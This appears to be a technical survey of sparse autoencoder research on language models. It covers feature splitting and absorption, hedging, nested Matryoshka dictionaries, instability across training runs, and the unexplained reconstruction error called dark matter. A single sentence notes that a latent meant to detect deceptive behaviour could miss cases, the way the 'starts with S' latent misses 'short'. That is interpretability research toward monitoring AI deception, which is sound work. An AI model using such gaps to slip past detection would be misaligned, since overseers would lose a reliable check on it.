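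They then compared the best two-latent dictionary of this kind with an untrained one. They drew 1,000 encoder directions at random from the same two clusters, used the same directions for the decoder, and tuned little more than an overall scale. The random dictionary had a lower total of reconstruction error and penalty at every penalty weight up to about 7. Above that, the comparison means little because the two-latent dictionary hardly ever fires. More data would not change the result, since the random dictionary does not depend on a training sample. When Makelov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with many latents on this data, those also converged to solutions with many active latents.

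The data has a total variance of 104, with 1 from each coordinate and another 4 from the position of the centres. Only 5 of that lies along the line through the centres, which is all that the two latents can reconstruct. The ideal dictionary therefore leaves at least 95% of the variance unexplained, and almost all of it is noise. The thousand random directions probably score better than the ideal dictionary by fitting some of this noise. This makes the construction a less direct model of splitting than it first appears, because the toy model of superposition has no noise and its activations are sparse sums of features. The construction does show that a dictionary can contain a great many latents, and score better for it, even when the data has no finer structure for them to represent.

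The same paper reports a case in a real language model, GPT-2 small. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is the name that occurs only once. The model has to track whether that name came first or second, which is a binary attribute. Makelov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on activations from one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. The dictionaries spread this attribute over ten or more latents. Each fired on a small set of prompts, with little overlap between the sets, and the researchers could not interpret any of the latents.

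Overfitting does not fully explain this, because dictionaries trained from other starting points or on other data produced position latents that were more similar than chance would predict. The model probably does not need ten kinds of position either. The team had computed one direction for each value of each attribute from labelled prompts, and those directions reconstructed the activations well and gave good control over the model's answers. But the team had chosen the attributes itself, studied one task in one small model, and acknowledged that the binary attribute might not belong to the best sparse description of the model's states. Changing the ten latents one at a time to see whether they do different things would settle the matter, but Shi and colleagues looked for a study that had done this and did not find one.

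Some splits are harmless. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that one dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B had separate latents for tokens starting with "l" and with "L". Anyone who wants to detect the letter can use both latents, and the researchers did not consider the split a problem. They were more worried about absorption, where a general latent fails to activate on seemingly arbitrary tokens.

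### Is there a best dictionary?

If splitting only revealed finer detail, it should stop once the dictionary is large enough. Leask and colleagues call the units in such a dictionary canonical and require them to be unique (there is no alternative list), complete (nothing is missing), and atomic (none breaks down into others).

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tested completeness by moving latents between dictionaries trained on the same activations. It used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. It matched each latent in a wider dictionary to the latent in a narrower one whose decoder direction had the highest cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2, adding a latent whose best match had a similarity below 0.7 usually improved the narrower dictionary's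 reconstruction. Adding one with a closer match usually made it worse, because the dictionary then counted the same information twice.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the unmatched latents to the smallest dictionary reduced its squared error by almost 10%. The full step from 768 to 1,536 latents reduced it by about 18%, so roughly half of the improvement came from new latents rather than from splitting old ones into finer versions.

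Some of the matched latents resembled several latents in the narrower dictionary at once, as they would if they were compounds. To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a wide GPT-2 dictionary. This meta-dictionary had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction, and it explained 55.47% of the variance. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system included a component for Californian cities. Given a description of the components, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The meta-dictionary's directions also resembled those of an ordinary dictionary of similar width, and replacing them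 with the ordinary ones reduced accuracy only slightly.

Neither test is decisive. Latents vary continuously from new to matched, and the researchers chose the cutoff by inspection, at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. The transplant also lets more latents fire on each token, which may account for part of the gain. Shi and colleagues note that the meta-dictionary reconstructs decoder weights and was not tested on activations or through interventions, so it doesn't show that the language model assembles its representation of Einstein from these parts.

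Another difficulty is that the conjecture about true features predicts much the same result. If the features in a cluster have similar directions, a small dictionary fitted to those directions will find what they share. The 55% could be the shared part and the other 45% whatever makes each latent distinct. It would be useful for a model to place a genuine Einstein feature near science and near German. So the meta-dictionary shows that wide dictionaries have a lot of internal structure, but it doesn't show whether their latents are compounds.

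Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several dictionary widths and choosing the one that suits the task. In their tests, the relation between width and accuracy differed across eight datasets. Their advice is close to what Weisberg calls multiple-models idealization. It is reasonable for someone who wants a classifier, but it leaves open which features the model has.

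### Training the same dictionary again

Researchers can test uniqueness without changing the width by training the same sparse autoencoder twice on the same data, from different random starting points, and comparing the latents. Leask and colleagues did this with two dictionaries of 3,072 latents and found that 94% of the latents in one had a match of at least 0.7 in the other. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found much less agreement, and concluded in 2025 that dictionaries trained on the same data learn different features.

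In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the starting point. For each latent, they counted the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a match of at least 0.7. The average share was about 75%, but few latents were close to it. About half, which they call stable, reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about a tenth, which they call unstable, reappeared in at most 5%.

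Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents to compensate. The unstable ones still had a much smaller effect on the reconstruction and on the model's predictions. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mention substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable latents, which more often correspond to phrases and broader meanings. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

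How many latents are unstable also depends on how the dictionary enforces sparsity. These figures are for GPT-2 dictionaries of the same width:

| Method | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
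| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

This may reconcile some of the conflicting results, since Leask and colleagues used a sparsity penalty and a much narrower dictionary. It also shows that a dictionary can be more stable without being less accurate. JumpReLU explains as much variance as the last TopK dictionary with a third as many unstable latents, although more of its latents are active at once.

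Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable latents are different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space. They illustrate this with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features have their own directions and another 20 lie in one plane. Dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though every run found the plane. Twenty directions in a plane overlap so heavily that many other sets of directions fit the data about as well.

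In GPT-2, too, the space that the unstable latents span in one run fits the unstable latents of other runs nearly as well as the space from their own run does. But this space is large. Its effective dimension is about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (59–65%), compared with about 80% for the stable latents. Agreement on a space that large is much weaker evidence than agreement on a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have shown one mechanism that can produce instability, not that it produces every unstable latent.

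All these counts rely on decoder directions, but Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have the same direction and never fire on the same token, as happens when a latent splits cleanly. Leask and colleagues report that in GPT-2, similarity in direction and similarity in firing mostly agree once the directions are fairly similar, so the counts are probably not far off. Still, a match can be partial. Suvorikova and colleagues compared dictionaries from different runs on a very small model trained on children's stories, and measured how much of each latent's activity corresponded to each latent in the other run. Two latents for "mom", "dad" and "my", one from each run, looked like the same feature. But the match accounted for 99% of one latent's activity and only 55% of the other's, so the feature's boundary differed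 between runs even though the dictionaries had the same width.

### Which assumption fails

This evidence counts against an assumption introduced with the sparse autoencoder, that sparsity is enough to identify the features. It doesn't contradict the toy model's account of storage. A network could hold sparse, one-dimensional features in overlapping directions, exactly as "Toy Models of Superposition" describes, and a sparse autoencoder could still split them.

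That assumption is generally false. The penalty can favour compounds, some splits don't affect the objective, and the latents in trained dictionaries change with width, method and starting point. The failure is only partial, since about half of the latents in the 96 GPT-2 runs recurred nearly every time, and something in the activations must account for that. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable group almost disappeared, so the recurring latents depend on what the model has learned. But a recurring latent could still be a compound that the objective rewards in every run. The evidence that wide dictionaries consist largely of compounds is suggestive at best, and whether language models have a single correct list of features remains open.

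## Why does a general feature fall silent where a specific one fires?

After an ordinary split, a user can find the new latents and combine them. Absorption is harder to notice because a general latent seems to represent a property and fires on most inputs that have it, but does not fire on a few where a more specific latent does.

### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues studied absorption using a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:". For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the word itself, then compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries from Google DeepMind.

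In one layer-3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 fires on words that begin with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S-words it catches, is 0.81 out of 1. But latent 6510 does not fire on "short", even though the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

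Latent 1085, the "short" latent, also carries the letter S. Its cosine similarity with the probe's S direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the reconstruction. The researchers then set latents to zero one at a time and measured the model's output score for S minus the average score for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered this margin by more than 6, and no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. The effect disappeared when they first took the S direction out of latent 1085, so the model's answer depended on that latent's S component.

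Someone who read only the passages where latent 6510 fires most strongly would see words beginning with S, but would not learn that the latent misses some S words. A latent for deceptive behaviour could have similar gaps, which is a good reason not to rely on a single latent to detect deception.

### How silence lowers the penalty

The sparsity penalty is enough to explain this. Let w₁ be the direction of "starts with S" and w₂ the direction of "short". Suppose that both have length one, that they are perpendicular, and that each feature has the value 1 when active. "Short" never occurs without "starts with S", so the activation is either 0, w₁ or w₁ + w₂. Chanin and colleagues consider a dictionary of two latents without biases, where δ can be any number from 0 to 1:

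| | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | w₁ − δw₂ | w₁ |
| Latent 2 | w₂ | w₂ + δw₁ |

At δ = 0, each latent matches one feature. To get a latent's value, take the dot product of its encoder with the activation and apply ReLU:

| Activation | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Reconstruction | Sum of latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w₁ | 1 | 0 | w₁ | 1 |
| w₁ + w₂ | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)w₁ + w₂ + δw₁ = w₁ + w₂ | 2 − δ |

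The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, because latent 2 supplies exactly as much of w₁ as latent 1 stops supplying. The penalty is not constant, though. If the parent feature occurs alone with probability 0.2 and together with the child with probability 0.1, the average sum is

0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × (2 − δ) = 0.4 − 0.1δ.

It falls from 0.4 at δ = 0 to 0.3 at δ = 1, where latent 1 no longer fires on "short" at all.

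Shi and colleagues point out that the construction lets the second decoder direction grow longer than one, which most training methods forbid. Fixing the length at one doesn't stop the general latent from falling silent. Latent 2 then has to fire at √(1 + δ²) to compensate, but the average still falls steadily, from 0.4 to about 0.34. They also note that comparing dictionaries within one family cannot show that the best dictionary overall absorbs.

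Chanin and colleagues trained a dictionary of four latents on four perpendicular features, and it recovered all four when the features were independent. When one feature occurred only with another, the dictionary showed absorption, meaning that the more general feature's latent stopped firing when the specific feature was present. The latents for the remaining two features stayed correct. Since the features were perpendicular, absorption does not require superposition.

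Absorption also occurs when the hierarchy is imperfect. In a version where the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. Absorption also occurred without an L1 penalty, in a BatchTopK dictionary. This type of dictionary keeps a fixed average number of latents per token, so a latent that stays silent frees a place for another.

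### How often it happens

To measure absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues collected words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents fired. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and its direction was at least slightly similar to the probe's. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including some they trained for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, average rates reached about 35% of the words that the probe classified correctly, and were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries.

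These figures are rough. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated how often the metric reports absorption where there is none. The metric also misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent fires weakly. It stops working around layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information from the word to the end of the prompt, so changing the word's activation has no effect.

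First letters are also an unusual kind of feature. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extends the test to families of concepts and replaces the intervention with a calculation of how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction. The revised test can be used in every layer, but it no longer shows that the model relies on the absorbing latent.

### Too few latents

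Absorption gets worse as dictionaries get wider, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that narrow dictionaries have the opposite fault, called hedging. When a dictionary has too few latents to give each feature its own, it mixes correlated features into the latents it has.

With the same numbers, suppose the dictionary has a single latent, which reconstructs each activation by projecting it onto one direction. If that direction is w₁, the dictionary misses w₂ whenever the child is present, and the average squared error is 0.1. The best direction is proportional to w₁ + 0.41w₂, which lowers the error to about 0.059. The latent then reconstructs "starts with S" slightly less accurately on every word, but its error on "short" is smaller. In hedging, minimizing reconstruction error adds part of the child to both the encoder and the decoder, whereas in absorption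 the sparsity penalty removes the child from the general latent's encoder.

Correlation between features is enough to cause hedging. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one picks up a negative component of the other. A strong enough L1 penalty prevented mixing when two features were only positively correlated, but it did not help when they formed a strict hierarchy or were negatively correlated.

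To look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B, the team added 64 latents to trained dictionaries, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. The movement was much larger in narrow dictionaries and was still above zero at 65,536 latents. In one case they added a single latent, which came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that moved most along the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

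Whether a mixed latent is a mistake depends on how the language model represents the features. The toy model of superposition merges correlated features when it has too few dimensions to keep them separate. As Shi and colleagues observe, a dictionary that copied such a merger would not match the list of input features but would still describe the network correctly.

### The wrong L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0, the average number of active latents, has a correct value. Researchers usually choose it by preference, since more active latents give better reconstruction and fewer are easier to read. The paper tests dictionaries on data built from 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. A dictionary with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. With an L0 of 18, it mixed some of them but still got many right, and with an L0 of 5, it got every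 latent at least partly wrong.

At an L0 of 5, the wrong dictionary also had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than a dictionary made of the true features and held to the same L0 (4.88). In a smaller example, training that started at the correct solution moved away from it when L0 was set slightly too low. The usual way of comparing dictionaries, by their reconstruction at equal L0, can therefore reject the correct one.

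They propose choosing the L0 at which decoder directions are, on average, closest to perpendicular, because mixing makes latents resemble each other. This method found the true L0 in the synthetic data. In Gemma 2 2B, it gave the same L0 at which small sets of latents best detected known concepts. From this, they conclude that most commonly used dictionaries have too low an L0.

The advice to avoid very low values seems sound, particularly since absorption is another reason to avoid them. The idea that there is one correct value is less certain. It assumes that a language model's activations are sums of a definite number of features, and the test for the correct value could mislead if true features form tight clusters of similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured.

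### Nested dictionaries

The best-known remedy for absorption comes from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. A Matryoshka dictionary, named after the Russian dolls, contains smaller dictionaries. The first 2,048 latents, for example, have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on up to the full width. Training minimizes the sum of the errors:

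L = Σₘ ‖a − âₘ‖²

where âₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. Some versions add a sparsity penalty at each level.

A gap in a general latent now increases the reconstruction error, because the specific latent that would fill it may not belong to the smaller dictionary. In the two-latent example, suppose that latent 1 also has to reconstruct the input without latent 2. On "short" it supplies only (1 − δ)w₁, which adds δ² to the squared error at the inner level. With a penalty of weight λ < 1 at both levels, the total loss is lowest at δ = λ instead of δ = 1, so a small penalty leaves only a little absorption.

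Bussmann and colleagues compared the method with ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries of 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary's latent for female words fired on "Lily", but in a wider dictionary that also had a latent for that name, the general latent no longer did. A Matryoshka dictionary also had a latent for "Lily", but its general latent still fired on the name. It took about 50% longer to train.

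The gain on absorption looks solid, and *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage over TopK in GPT-2 small. Claims that Matryoshka latents are better in general have weaker support. They rest partly on two scores for how cleanly latents separate concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found that one score varied by 16–39% between repeated runs on the same dictionary at some settings. Shi and colleagues report that the other ranked a dictionary of true features with exact values below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries.

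Nesting also brings hedging back, because the inner dictionaries are narrow. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso gave the inner levels less weight to counter this. Hedging adds some of the child to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the two errors roughly cancel at the right weight. In a toy example with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. In Gemma 2 2B, a moderate reduction improved several scores, but no single weight can be right for every feature, and some hedging and absorption remained.

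Specific features may suffer too. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which a general latent such as "fruit" replaces the latents for apple, banana and pear. In their model, each child's direction is the parent's direction plus a part of its own with length α, and each active latent costs λ. If k children are active, separate latents cost λk and leave no error. The parent's latent alone costs λ and leaves an error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

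λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With two active children and α = 1, this happens when λ is above 2. If nested training guarantees the parent a latent, a child's own part is worth encoding only when λ is below α², which is 1 here. So when λ is between 1 and 2, a nested dictionary would drop details that separate child latents would have kept.

### Imposed or discovered?

Shi and colleagues object that nesting supplies a hierarchy in advance and does not show that the language model uses one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that in ordinary training only the reconstruction term is directly tied to the model's behaviour. Nesting adds reconstruction terms, but the designer chooses the number and size of the levels. Shi and colleagues also report that on synthetic data whose features fire at a constant rate, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features and Matryoshka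 recovered 0.03%. Because Matryoshka does so badly on some data, it cannot be a neutral test of whether a hierarchy exists.

Cao and colleagues make the hierarchy more explicit. Their Tree SAE assigns each specific latent a parent and lets it fire only when the parent does. The Tree SAE shows about as little absorption as a Matryoshka dictionary, but its rule does not guarantee that a child's concept belongs under its parent's. In one tree, a latent for words such as "today" and "morning" had an apparent child that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", because the parent also fired weakly on those words. The researchers therefore also require both decoder directions to align with a probe for the child's concept. Their trees contain more pairs that pass this test than other dictionaries do, but some pairs still fail it, and an unusually large number of latents never fire.

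The objection is weak for first letters. The probe found an S direction in the model's activations without using a dictionary, and latent 1085 affected the model's answer for "short" mainly through that direction. A latent that fires on all S words is therefore closer to the truth than one with gaps. Most concepts have no such independent check. Zhang and colleagues tried interventions on families of related nouns in Pythia-160m, a small open model. Adding a family's general direction made the model favour the category's name, but adding a specific member's direction worked equally well. This is evidence that the model uses the family's directions, but not that the general one is a feature in its own right.

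## What do dictionaries leave unexplained, and is that error irreducible?

Splitting and absorption concern how a dictionary divides up the part of an activation that it reconstructs. No dictionary trained on a language model reconstructs the whole activation. For an activation a and its reconstruction â, the part left over is the residual, or reconstruction error:

e = a − â

This error shrinks as dictionaries grow, as it should if sparse autoencoders are a rough approximation that researchers can improve, but it levels off well above zero. Researchers call the unexplained part "dark matter", though they use the term for several different things.

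### What the name refers to

The phrase "dark matter" comes from a note by Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Anthropic had trained a dictionary that found about 13 million features in its model Claude. Some stood for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, Claude probably has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary found. Olah and Jermyn suggested that most features may be too rare for any practical dictionary to find, and compared dictionary learning to a telescope that shows only the brighter stars. They used "dark matter" for the features that dictionaries miss, which they thought less important because they are uncommon.

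A dictionary can miss a huge number of rare features and still have a small error. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe a simple model in which a dictionary learns features in order of frequency. Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with probability proportional to 1/i^1.5, and all features are perpendicular and equally strong. A dictionary that has learned the most common million out of 100 million features misses 99% of them, but the missing features make up less than 0.1% of the activations' total squared length. Michaud and colleagues use this exponent in a simulation, but they do not know the right value for a real model. A smaller exponent would leave more error.

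Three other quantities now share the name:

| Quantity | Share of what | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance | Variance of the activations | At most 35%, Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Influence through error terms | Weighted paths from input to output in a circuit | 39%, an 18-layer model |
| Prompts without a satisfying explanation | Prompts that researchers tried | About three quarters, Claude 3.5 Haiku |

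Shi and colleagues warn that these figures cannot be converted into one another. The last figure is also a judgement by the researchers who made the explanations, and they called it hard to quantify.

The same dictionary can seem excellent or poor depending on how its error is measured. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4. They replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text. On a scale where setting the activations to zero scores 0% and leaving them unchanged scores 100%, the reconstructions scored 98.2%. But the predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Gao and colleagues prefer the second measure, because zeroing the activations does so much damage that even a poor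 reconstruction scores well on the first.

### The constant in the scaling fits

Gao and colleagues also trained dictionaries of many widths and fitted a curve to the reconstruction error. With N latents, the curve has the form

L(N) = A·N^(−b) + c.

The first term falls towards zero as the dictionary grows, while the constant c stays the same. Including the constant made the fit substantially better.

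Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same shape in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active per token. Their fit for the fraction of variance unexplained is

0.186 + 2.708 × N^(−0.317).

| Latents | Falling term | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.186 | 0.31 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.186 | 0.22 |
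| 16,777,216 (extrapolated) | 0.014 | 0.186 | 0.20 |

Making the dictionary 64 times wider removes almost three quarters of the falling term but less than a third of the total error. Another sixteenfold increase would lower the total by only two percentage points. If the falling term represents features that the dictionary has yet to learn, then the features still missing at a million latents together account for about 3% of the variance, however many there are, and the other 19% needs a different explanation.

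This 19% is not necessarily irreducible. Gao and colleagues point out that an arbitrarily large autoencoder could reconstruct its input perfectly. With enough latents, every activation would have one pointing almost exactly along it, so a single active latent would be enough to reconstruct it. Such a dictionary would be useless for interpretation because it would just list possible activations. But the lowest achievable error still goes to zero as the dictionary grows, so the constant can only describe a limited range of widths or a particular way of training.

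The constant also depends on k, the number of latents active on each token, which the researcher chooses. In the joint fit for GPT-4, the constant equals e^(−1.32) × k^(−0.085), where e is the base of natural logarithms. That gives 0.20 for 32 active latents and 0.16 for 512.

A term that falls very slowly as the dictionary grows can also look like a constant. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on random Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions, the same number as GPT-2 small's activations. The error fell with an exponent of about −0.04, compared with −0.26 for the real activations. Halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents at −0.26 and about 34 million times as many at −0.04. Between 16,384 and 1,048,576 latents, a term with an exponent of −0.04 falls by only 15%, which would be hard to distinguish from a constant in a fit to a few widths. Gao and colleagues favour a similar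 explanation: they suspect that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, perhaps including some pure noise. The error would then be reducible in principle, but the dictionary needed would be too large to train.

Training problems can also flatten the curve. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in one of Anthropic's dictionaries were still in use, so its nominal width was nearly three times its real one. In their own largest dictionary, only 7% of latents were dead, but they lacked the computing power to train it to convergence.

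The training method can cause a large error even when the data has the form that dictionaries assume and the width is right. Korznikov and colleagues showed this in a 2026 experiment described by Shi and colleagues. They made activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries of exactly 3,200 latents at matching sparsity. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries left about a third of the variance unexplained and closely matched only three of the 3,200 directions. TopK succeeded on the same synthetic data, though Matryoshka failed, so the data contained enough information to find the directions. However, random directions are not a realistic model of language, and the experiment doesn't show that the constant for Gemma arises in the same way.

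Calling the error "irreducible" is too strong. The fits support the narrower claim that, with current methods and a fixed number of active latents, widening the dictionary alone will probably not remove most of the error at any practical size. Known bounds on interference do not explain the constant term in the fits, because they concern a different reconstruction problem.

### How predictable is the error?

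To check whether the error is mostly noise, Engels and colleagues tried to predict it from the original activation with a linear map. They used dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and text from the Pile, a large public collection. For each dictionary, they fitted the map on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000.

Averaged over the coordinates of the error vector, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance, depending on the dictionary. Shi and colleagues caution that this average is not necessarily the share of the total error variance explained. The average fell as dictionaries got wider or allowed more active latents. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with a linear probe explaining 70% to 95% of its variance.

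Features missing from the dictionary would produce errors of this kind. Suppose an activation is f₁w₁ + f₂w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, and the dictionary has a latent only for w₁. The error is then f₂w₂, which a linear map can recover exactly by projecting the activation onto w₂. If the dictionary has both latents but the second stays inactive when its value is below a threshold, the error depends on that threshold, and a linear map can only approximate the error.

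The squared length is similarly predictable. Suppose the feature directions wᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature is either off or on with a fixed value sᵢ. The activation's squared length is then the sum of sᵢ² over the active features. This equals the activation's dot product with Σᵢsᵢwᵢ, so a linear probe can predict it perfectly. If the values vary and the directions overlap somewhat, the prediction becomes approximate. Engels and colleagues could predict the squared length of the whole activation almost perfectly, which fits the picture of activations as sums of sparse features.

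The map was predicting more than shrinkage in the reconstructions. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. Uniform shrinkage would leave an error that points the same way as the activation, which the map could predict easily, but the cosine similarity between the predicted error and the activation was only about 0.5.

Larger dictionaries also have relatively high error in most of the contexts where smaller ones do. Multiplying a small dictionary's squared error on each token by one fixed number gives a good prediction of a larger dictionary's squared error on that token.

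### A split into three parts

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues propose that the error is a sum of three things:

e = features not yet learned + dense part + introduced error

The dense part is the portion of the activation that is neither a sparse sum of directions nor contained in a low-dimensional subspace. It could be noise or some other kind of representation. A sparse dictionary cannot learn it, because that would take too many active latents. The dictionary itself causes the introduced error by learning a direction slightly wrong or giving a latent the wrong value.

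They cannot observe these parts directly, so they estimate them from how the nonlinear error and the total error change with dictionary width. The nonlinear error is what remains after they subtract the linear prediction from the error. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, it stays about the same at every width if the number of active latents is fixed, and they attribute it mainly to introduced error. The total error levels off at a higher value, 0.186 in their fit. They attribute the gap between the two levels to the dense part, and the error that still falls with width to features not yet learned.

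By a rough calculation, the linear and nonlinear errors at 16,384 latents are each about 0.155 of the activation's variance. The linear error consists of about 0.03 for the dense part and 0.125 for features not yet learned. At a million latents, the unlearned features shrink to about 0.03, and introduced error would make up around 70% of what is missing. On this account, most of the dark matter in a wide dictionary is not hidden structure in the language model.

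The split assumes that no introduced error can be predicted linearly. Where this assumption fails, the method underestimates introduced error and overestimates the dense part. Shrinkage violates the assumption because the dictionary causes it and a linear map can predict it.

The method can also overestimate introduced error. If the directions of unlearned features overlap with those of learned ones, a linear map cannot separate them completely, and the method counts part of the unlearned features as introduced error. This is a serious difficulty because superposition predicts such overlap.

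Engels and colleagues tested the method on activations made from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time. They left out some of the directions to imitate an imperfect dictionary, so all of the error came from missing features and the estimated introduced error should have been zero. Instead, the method failed to account for part of the activation, and did worst when an intermediate number of directions was missing. It worked much better on activations made from a real dictionary's latents. When the team added noise to those activations, the estimated dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of noise. When they added noise to the reconstruction, the estimated introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the amount. They suspect that random vectors are a poor imitation of a language model's activations. Even if they are right, a method that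 works on one kind of overlap and fails on another needs more testing before anyone relies on its percentages.

Other checks also support the split, but the differences are small. The team trained new dictionaries on each part of the error from one Gemma dictionary. The one trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear error left 59%. The linear-error dictionary's latents were also about five percentage points easier to predict from verbal descriptions. Since the other dictionary still explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, that error contains a good deal of structure, although some of it could be structure in the original dictionary's mistakes.

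The team also replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a search algorithm that chooses the active latents separately for each activation and leaves the decoder directions unchanged. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. So the original encoder's choice of latents cannot be the main source of the nonlinear error, at least as far as this algorithm can improve on it. Either the decoder directions are wrong or some of the nonlinear error comes from outside the dictionary, possibly from features that lie on curves.

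In the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined, the nonlinear error appeared to fall somewhat as dictionaries got wider, though those layers had fewer dictionaries to compare.

### Error terms in circuits

Variance measures the size of an error, not its effect on what the model does. Engels and colleagues tested that effect by adding each part of the error back to the reconstruction before the model continued its computation. Both parts improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so leaving out the nonlinear error had made the predictions worse.

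Researchers who trace circuits, the chains of latents that lead to a particular output, keep the error as an explicit term called an error node, which they can remove to see the effect. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this for circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents. According to Shi and colleagues, removing the errors in the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer reads and adds to, did severe damage. Removing the errors in the outputs of attention layers and MLPs (the blocks of neurons between attention layers) did less damage.

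*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a report on preliminary results from an AI Safety Camp project, replicates this difference in Gemma 2 2B. The task uses phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which the model should continue with a plural verb such as "go" because the subject is "girls". The project measured a circuit's faithfulness as

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

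where m is the model's preference for the correct verb form, M is the full model, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average value. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model.

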